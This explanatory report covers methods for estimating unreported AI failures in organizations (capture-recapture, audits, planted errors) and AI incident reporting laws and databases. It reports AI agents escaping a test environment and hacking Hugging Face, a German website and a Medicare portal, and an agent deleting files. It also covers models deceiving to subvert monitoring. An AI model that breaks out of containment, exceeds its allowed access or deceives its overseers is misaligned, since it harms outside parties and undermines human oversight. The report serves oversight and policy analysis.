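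### Estimating a total from two incomplete lists

Capture-recapture estimates a total from the overlap between incomplete lists. Ecologists use it to estimate fish populations by marking and releasing one catch, then counting how many fish in a second catch are marked.

Suppose staff filed 60 tickets about AI failures last year, and a team of reviewers who searched the company's documents found 50 failures. Ten failures are on both lists, so the company knows of $60 + 50 - 10 = 100$. Of the 50 that the reviewers found, 10 had a ticket, which suggests that tickets cover 20% of all failures. If 60 is 20% of the total, the total is 300. With $n_1$ and $n_2$ failures on the two lists and $m$ on both, the formula is

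$$\hat N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}.$$

This tends to be too high when the overlap is small. Chapman's correction reduces that bias:

$$\hat N = \frac{(n_1 + 1)(n_2 + 1)}{m + 1} - 1 = \frac{61 \times 51}{11} - 1 \approx 282.$$

The standard error is about 65, so the 95% confidence interval is roughly 150 to 410. The estimate also depends heavily on matching the lists correctly. If three of the ten matches were missed because the tickets described the failures vaguely, the basic formula would give 429 instead of 300.

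A more serious problem is that some failures are easy for everyone to see, so a failure with a ticket is more likely than others to turn up in the review. The method assumes it is equally likely. The example below uses invented numbers, with 100 obvious failures, such as a garbled table, and 200 subtle ones, such as a plausible but wrong growth rate.

| Kind of failure | True number | Tickets | Found by reviewers | Expected on both lists |
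|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 100 | 50 | 40 | 20 |
| Subtle | 200 | 10 | 10 | 0.5 |
| All | 300 | 60 | 50 | 20.5 |

The lists are as long as before, but they overlap more because both consist mainly of obvious failures. The basic formula gives $60 \times 50 / 20.5 = 146$, less than half the true number. Failures that neither staff nor reviewers could recognize are a worse problem, because they appear on neither list. Another 400 of them would leave the estimate at 146.

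Applying the formula separately to each kind of failure would correct the estimate in the example, giving 100 obvious and 200 subtle failures. But when the expected overlap is only 0.5, the lists will usually share one subtle failure or none, which makes the estimate for that group almost worthless.

The estimate can also be too high. In the original example, if staff correct half of the ticketed failures before the reviewers arrive, the reviewers find 45 failures instead of 50, and the overlap drops from 10 to 5. The formula then gives $60 \times 45 / 5 = 540$ instead of 300. Reviewers should therefore look at documents as they were before any correction. Shared visibility, which lowers the estimate, is probably the larger problem in most organizations, so it is safer to treat a capture-recapture estimate as a rough minimum.

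Published figures don't always allow this calculation. In the hospital study by Classen and colleagues, the injuries found by the three methods add up to 393, the study's total. Either no two methods found the same injury, or the study credited each injury to only one method. If the overlap between chart review and voluntary reports was zero, the basic formula would divide by zero, and Chapman's would give about 1,770 injuries. That estimate isn't credible, because the chart review missed so few injured patients at the hospital that checked.

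An anonymous survey is hard to use as one of the lists, because someone has to match each failure to a ticket. An outside body could ask respondents for a document number without asking who noticed the error, although the number may reveal who was involved.

### Random audits

A random audit can find failures that nobody noticed, whereas tickets and surveys depend on someone having noticed them. Auditors select finished work at random and check it in detail against the original sources.

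Suppose a company produces 20,000 AI-assisted documents a year. Auditors check 400 of them and find a serious AI error in 12, or 3%. At that rate, about 600 of the year's documents would contain a serious AI error, with a 95% confidence interval of about 350 to 1,030. If staff filed tickets for 60 of the year's faulty documents, the reporting ratio is about 10%, with a range of 6% to 17%.

The company needs a complete list of documents to sample from. If it audits only the documents staff have labeled as AI-assisted, it misses all concealed use, where errors are probably less likely to be discovered. Sampling from all documents avoids this, but auditors then have to work out which errors came from AI, and often they can't. For AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, the company should sample whole runs from the logs, because a mistake such as deleting a file doesn't appear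 in any finished document.

An audit that finds no failures still gives an upper limit on the failure rate. If $n$ randomly chosen documents contain no failure, the true rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. For 400 documents, the limit is 0.75%, or up to 150 faulty documents in a collection of 20,000. Showing that fewer than one in 10,000 documents contains a failure would take about 30,000 checks with no failures found, so an audit of 400 can't rule out rare but disastrous failures.

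Auditors can find more errors in the same number of documents by focusing on those with a trigger, such as a later correction, but this does not necessarily improve the estimate of the total. Suppose 2,000 of the documents have a trigger and 10% of these contain a serious error, compared with 2% of the other 18,000. Auditing 200 from each group would find about 24 errors, while a simple random sample of 400 would find about 11. The additional examples help auditors learn what goes wrong. But the estimated total would be slightly less precise, because 360 of the 560 faulty documents have no trigger and only half of the audit covers that group.

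The auditors will miss some errors too. If they find only 80% of the errors in the documents they read, the estimate of 600 should be 750. Having two auditors check the same documents independently gives some idea of how many they miss, although both will tend to overlook the same subtle errors.

### Planted errors

An organization can measure how many errors people miss by putting known errors into AI output before staff review it, then counting how many they correct and how many they report. Because the organization knows where it put each error, it can identify the ones nobody noticed.

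Suppose an organization plants 200 errors in AI output over a year. Staff correct 90 of them, or 45%, and report 30, a third of those they caught. The staff surveys described earlier don't provide these rates because they count people who have ever relied on unchecked AI output, not the share of errors that gets through.

If staff report real errors at the same 15% rate as planted ones, then 60 tickets about real errors imply 400 real errors in total. Sampling error in the 15% rate alone gives a range of about 290 to 560.

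The audit provides a check on this. It found errors that had survived review in about 600 finished documents. If staff catch 45% of errors before a document is finished, these 600 are the remaining 55%, and AI made about 1,090 errors in total (assuming one per document). Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between 400 and 1,090. The most likely reason is that staff spot or report the planted errors more easily than real ones. In that case, the true catch rate is below 45% and the total is probably below 1,090.

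The best way to make planted errors realistic is to reuse real ones that an audit has found, such as a wrong but plausible revenue figure. Errors invented for the test are likely to be too obvious. Even realistic planted errors can't represent kinds of failure that auditors have never recognized.

A planted error that reaches a client is a real failure, so someone has to keep a list of the planted errors and remove any that remain before the work goes out. Planting errors in live medical or payment systems would be reckless, and using old cases in a copy of the system would be safer. Staff should know that the company runs such tests, though not when. They may then check more carefully. That isn't a bad outcome, but it makes the measured catch rate too high. If managers use the results to punish individuals, people will probably start reporting anything that looks planted and become more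 guarded about their own mistakes.

### Asking AI systems about their own failures

Since AI agents now do much of the work unsupervised, an organization might want to ask them what went wrong. *Hidden Topics* (Chupilkin, 2026) tested whether a list experiment can get answers from language models that direct questions don't. It used Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-5, all since superseded. Each model read two true statements and two false ones, such as "The Earth is flat", and said how many it agreed with. In other runs, the list also included a controversial statement, such as "Torture can sometimes be justified." Chupilkin ran each version 100 times per model.

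Adding a statement about mass surveillance raised the average count for all three models. Statements about torture, discrimination and a first nuclear strike also raised it for Sonnet and Gemini. When Chupilkin asked for a yes or no instead, Sonnet agreed with none of the four statements, and Gemini and GPT-5 agreed only with the one about surveillance. As a check, Chupilkin added "The Sun rises in the West", which had no effect on the counts.

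Chupilkin interprets the difference as approval that the models suppress when asked directly. But the list hardly conceals the answer. A model that gets basic facts right will always count two of the four harmless statements, so an answer of "3" reveals agreement with the fifth as clearly as a "yes" would. The difference may therefore come from the format, since training may have taught models to avoid saying "yes" to a question about torture without teaching them to leave a statement about it out of a count. The check with the Sun shows that a longer list doesn't always raise the count, but it doesn't show how models count harmless statements that are open to debate.

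The experiment also measured agreement with opinions, which is very different from reporting failures. An agent can't count an error it hasn't detected, and it usually has no record of earlier sessions unless the operator provides one. Repeating the question 100 times doesn't help with either problem, because the answers all come from the same model. Where logs exist, auditors can read them without asking the agent.

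A simpler approach is to have the agent list possible errors at the end of each task, and to test those lists by planting errors. If the agent flags 30 of 100 planted errors, its lists catch roughly 30% of errors of that kind. An organization could also compare the agent's lists with staff tickets in a capture-recapture estimate, but the lists and tickets would probably both contain mostly obvious errors, so the estimated total would again be too low.

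## What the estimates can do for incident databases and oversight

Audits, planted errors and staff surveys are ways to estimate how often an organization's AI fails. Outsiders see only the failures that reach the news, a regulator or a public database. Estimates of AI use and of unreported failures can show how far the number of those cases can be trusted as a measure of safety.

### What incident databases count

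The AI Incident Database is a public archive of AI harms built mostly from news articles. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) put its size at over 750 incidents, drawn from more than 3,000 third-party reports. When someone submits an article, an editor checks whether it describes a specific event, whether the event caused or nearly caused harm, and whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. Each event gets one record, which also holds any later articles about it.

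The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses software for most of this work. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those that cover the same event. Language models then sort about 1,000 AI-related events a day into incidents (actual harm), hazards (potential harm) and unrelated events. The software adds new articles to an event for four days and will probably treat any later ones as a separate event. A story that stays in the news for months could therefore be one incident in the first database and several in the Monitor.

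The monitor can also count many cases as one. On 21 May 2026, it recorded the large American survey of student cheating as a single "AI Incident", under the title *Widespread AI-Assisted Cheating Among University Students in the US*. The survey's estimate implies that roughly 5,700 of its respondents had cheated with AI. Together they add as much to the monitor's total as one self-driving car crash. The AI Incident Database would probably not have opened a record, because the survey doesn't describe a specific event.

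Neither organization claims its count is complete. The OECD says the incidents it records are probably only a subset of those worldwide. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) warns that wealthy countries, prominent companies and spectacular events are likely to be overrepresented, while harms inside private organizations may be underrepresented. It also says that the database can't supply the denominator for a risk rate.

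Calculating a failure rate requires knowing how many opportunities for failure there were. The AI Incident Database website compares AI with aviation, where fatalities per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970. Nobody has an equivalent of passenger miles for AI, and concealed use is one reason. Suppose a database lists 40 incidents at law firms and 20 at hospitals. If the law firms produced 4 million AI-assisted documents that year and the hospitals 1 million, the hospitals had twice as many incidents per document. But if hospital staff concealed another million AI-assisted documents, the two rates were the same. An estimate of concealed use can correct this kind of error if it counts tasks and not just people.

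The comparison also requires knowing what share of failures became public. In the invented example at the start, 6 of 1,000 failures reached an outside body, so each public record represented about 170 failures. A sector that disclosed 12 in 1,000 would look twice as dangerous, even if its tools and errors were the same.

### The reporting ratio

With $r$ reported failures and an estimated $\hat N$ that occurred, the reporting ratio is

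$$\hat R = \frac{r}{\hat N}.$$

Suppose a company receives 60 reports of AI failures in one year and 120 in the next, while the estimated number of failures falls from 300 to 240. If the estimates are right, failures fell by a fifth and the share reported rose from 20% to 50%, probably because people became much more willing or able to report them. Someone who saw only the reports would conclude that the AI had become twice as unreliable.

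The count of reports is exact, so all the uncertainty in the ratio comes from the estimate of failures. In the table, the 95% confidence intervals for failures run from a third below the estimate to half above it, which is fairly narrow for this kind of work.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 60 | 120 |
| Estimated failures | 300 (200 to 450) | 240 (160 to 360) |
| Reporting ratio | 20% (13% to 30%) | 50% (33% to 75%) |

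The highest plausible number of failures gives the lowest plausible ratio, and vice versa. If the errors in the two years are independent, the ratio rose by a factor of between 1.4 and 4.4, so reporting almost certainly improved. The evidence about safety is much weaker, because failures could have fallen by as much as 55% or risen by as much as 42%.

Showing that failures really fell by a fifth would take far more work. Auditors checking documents at random would need to find about 170 errors in the first year and 140 in the second to make chance an unlikely explanation. At an error rate of 3%, they would have to check several thousand documents each year. A company that can't check that many can still learn whether its reporting is improving, because a change by a factor of 2.5 is much easier to detect than a change of 20%.

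A larger sample won't correct a denominator that leaves out some failures. In the earlier example, an organization trained staff to check AI output, and they then recognized 50% more failures and reported 50% more. The AI failed as often as before, so the true ratio of reported to total failures rose from 6% to 9%. A staff survey would have missed the failures that staff didn't recognize, so it would have put the ratio at 30% in both years and shown failures rising by half. A random audit is less prone to this error.

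The reports and the estimate also have to cover the same kind of failure. If 40 of the 120 reports in the second year concern trivial errors that the auditors wouldn't count, the ratio is 33% instead of 50%.

### Which failures the law requires companies to report

This is how the main reporting duties stand in early December 2026:

| Law | Who reports | Deadline | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
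| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers | Generally 15 days | From 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products |
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Providers | Without undue delay | Since 2 August 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or injury is imminent | Since 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | From 1 January 2027 |

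The EU had planned to apply its rules for high-risk systems from August 2026, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the dates. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates and lists employment among the high-risk fields. The Act's duty to report serious incidents with high-risk systems depends on those rules, so it seems no provider has to report one yet. A "serious incident" under the Act involves death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

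The American laws cover far fewer companies. A frontier model is one that took more than $10^{26}$ computing operations to train, which limits the duty to a small number of AI developers. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that California, New York and Illinois all define a "critical safety incident" identically. The text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lists four kinds:

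- unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning that one incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

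Every category except deception requires actual harm, so stealing a frontier model's weights would not meet the definition if the theft hurt nobody.

Most failures in an ordinary company fall outside all of these laws. An AI assistant may put a wrong revenue figure in a client's report, and the client may lose a contract as a result. An agent may delete a project folder that takes a month to rebuild. An AI tool may get a dosage wrong in a leaflet, and a colleague may catch the error before the leaflet is printed. The American laws put no duty on the employer in any of these cases, and the European ones would apply only if the system were high-risk and the harm serious. Other laws may still apply, for example if an employee pastes personal data into a chatbot.

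The public will also learn little from the reports that companies do file. A New York report needs to include only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident arose from internal use. The reports are exempt from the state's public-records law, and the state will publish anonymized totals starting in 2028. California has to start publishing anonymized annual reports by 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips. The laws cover so few developers that either state may have to choose between publishing almost no detail and revealing which company was involved.

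### Incidents that came out late or in part

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. On 21 July, OpenAI said they were its own. Fortune (2026) then asked whether the models had reached the "critical" danger level in OpenAI's safety policy, and the company didn't answer directly. More details came out over the next month. At a security conference, OpenAI staff revealed that the agents had worked together without human involvement, which Fortune (2026) called "even more concerning".

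None of this came out through mandatory reporting. According to the news site Mission Local, a California official told a hearing on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" of SB 53. Arnold and Llerena had written in July that the law arguably didn't apply, mainly because the incident caused no physical injury and only limited financial damage.

OpenAI let two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate. But Mission Local reports that their investigation covered only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards and response had worked. They could therefore describe what the agents did, but not how long the company had known enough to stop them.

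Other cases took longer to emerge. In May, OpenAI agents hijacked a German website, but the public learned of the company's connection only months later, from Reuters. In June, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal. The Australian government heard about it only in September, according to Information Age in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

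By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June (Fortune, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, 2026). A database that counted cases by publication date would show a wave of failures in late summer and fall, although most happened in spring and early summer. Counting by event date is better, but the count for any recent month will look low until the late disclosures arrive. Someone who counted June's incidents at the end of June, for example, would have missed the Medicare breach.

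The 19 cases are also weak evidence of how OpenAI compares with its competitors. Anthropic and Meta disclosed incidents of their own that summer, and a developer that published none might have had none, missed them, or chosen not to disclose them. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has since asked the state to strengthen the law. A company that discloses a lot has an interest in rules that require others to do the same.

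### How to learn about more failures

The most direct remedy is to widen compulsory reporting and enforce it with penalties. Companies know far more than governments about how their models fail, and Arnold and Llerena point out that under a voluntary system, the companies that share the most attract the most scrutiny. They propose basing the duty to report on how much an event would teach the government or the public, so unexpected behavior or a failed safeguard would count even if nobody was hurt. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), by Scott Singer and colleagues, describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy and says California still has to ensure that it receives enough information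 about serious incidents.

Penalties for failing to report an incident deter companies only if someone might discover the failure. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. If a company thinks there is a one in ten chance that outsiders will find out about an incident, the expected first fine is at most $100,000. The penalties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so the expected fine is less than 0.02% of revenue. Damage to the company's reputation will usually matter more, but fear of it could just as easily discourage a report as encourage one.

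Confidential reporting without blame is meant to remove people's reasons for staying silent. In US aviation, pilots and other staff can send reports to NASA, which doesn't regulate them, and NASA removes the names. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. The best argument for copying this system is that it covers near misses and small errors, which no penalty regime could realistically do, and that the reports describe how things went wrong. Arnold and Llerena suggest a version for companies, which could anonymize and pool their reports so that nobody suffers for finding a problem.

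However, aviation's culture of reporting took decades to build, and a pilot has a personal license to protect. An employee who conceals AI use risks a reprimand from their employer, which an outside agency can't waive, so the employer would have to make the same promise. Confidential reports also come only from people who choose to write, so they can't provide a rate. As the pilot survey suggested, even aviation's official systems miss many ordinary events.

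Whistleblower protection is meant for cases where a company knows about a serious failure and hides it. An insider with documents can identify the incident, the date and the people who decided to say nothing, which no survey can do. According to CalMatters (2025), SB 53 protects employees whose work involves assessing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. An engineer who comes across a failure while working on something else may therefore have less protection than a risk assessor who reads about it later, even though the engineer is the better witness.

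Even with generous protection, people have to decide whether a single disclosure is worth risking their career, and most will probably stay silent about anything short of a disaster. The number of whistleblower complaints is also a poor measure of how many people have something to report, because it can be low either when a company is safe or when its staff are afraid.

An independent, anonymous staff survey can help separate those two explanations. None of the American laws described here mentions one, and no AI developer seems to have published an independent survey of how many failures or safety concerns its staff kept to themselves. A developer could plausibly agree to one, since the garment maker that hosted the first field test of hard garbling let outside researchers ask its workers about harassment, a subject at least as uncomfortable for an employer. New York's regulator may already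 have the power to ask for something similar, because the RAISE Act lets it consider additional reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency.

The usefulness of such a survey would depend on what it asks. Suppose 1,000 employees of an AI developer say by secret ballot whether they know of an agent that broke into an outside system in the past 90 days without the company reporting it. If 30 say yes, they could all mean the same incident or 30 different ones. Some of them will also have misread the question. In the Swiss survey described earlier, about 2% to 3% of people, when asked directly, claimed to have conditions that almost nobody has. The same error rate here would produce 20 to 30 false yes answers, so 30 people could say yes even if there were no unreported incidents.

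The survey would work much better if it asked about a more common experience, such as "In the past 90 days, I kept a safety concern about one of our models to myself because I feared the consequences." If 20% agree, the margin of error is about 2.5 percentage points, and false answers can explain only a small part of the figure. The result shows whether a regulator should believe a developer that reports no failures, although it doesn't measure how many occurred.

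### Objections to surveys

Survey estimates can help a regulator decide where to send investigators. Suppose two developers each file no reports for a year, but 3% of staff at one and 25% at the other say they withheld a concern. The second developer is the better place to start, even though the survey doesn't identify specific incidents to inspect or fix. For rare, severe failures, that limitation is almost reason enough not to use a survey, and money spent on logs, audits and investigators will usually achieve more.

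The last page of the survey could also direct people to a confidential reporting channel. Respondents who had just admitted to withholding a concern could report it there, giving details that the survey can't collect. The survey and the channel would need separate systems so that nobody could link a report to its sender's survey answers.

A more serious risk is that a published rate becomes a target. The company in the earlier example had 60 reports and an estimated 300 failures. It could raise its rate from 20% to 50% by encouraging staff to file another 90 reports, even trivial ones. It could also reach 50% without any new reports by persuading staff to mention fewer failures in the survey, so that the estimate fell to 120. Managers may be able to do this without threats, just by reminding staff that "our competitors will see these results", because staff already have reasons to want a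 low total.

Some measures offer partial protection. An outside body can audit a random sample of documents or agent runs, which a company can't coach. Regulators could receive each company's figures in confidence and publish only the industry total. They should also avoid attaching fines or rankings to the ratio, because it is most informative when nobody gains by changing it. This policy will be politically hard to sustain after a bad incident, when legislators will want to know which company scored worst.

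Finally, firms may prefer not to know how much goes unreported. Under the RAISE Act, a developer has 72 hours to report an incident after determining that it occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe so. A survey result alone would probably not start that period, because it doesn't identify an incident. But a cautious lawyer might still advise against running the survey, since a record that a quarter of staff had withheld safety concerns would look terrible in court. Arnold and Llerena describe the same incentive for risk assessments: if only an assessment can trigger the duty to report, and the law sets no minimum standard for assessments, a company gains by doing fewer of them or doing them badly.

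Voluntary surveys will therefore attract mainly the companies that expect a good result, or those whose managers really want to find problems. Lawmakers could require every large developer to admit an outside surveyor once a year, so that no developer could avoid looking for problems. They could also keep the results out of lawsuits, as US law already does for some hospital safety reports, which would reduce the legal risk of finding problems. It makes sense to do both, because a requirement alone would probably lead to surveys designed to find nothing, and protection alone would leave out the companies that most need a survey. The protection should cover only the survey, because a company that learns of a specific incident in any other way should still have to report it.
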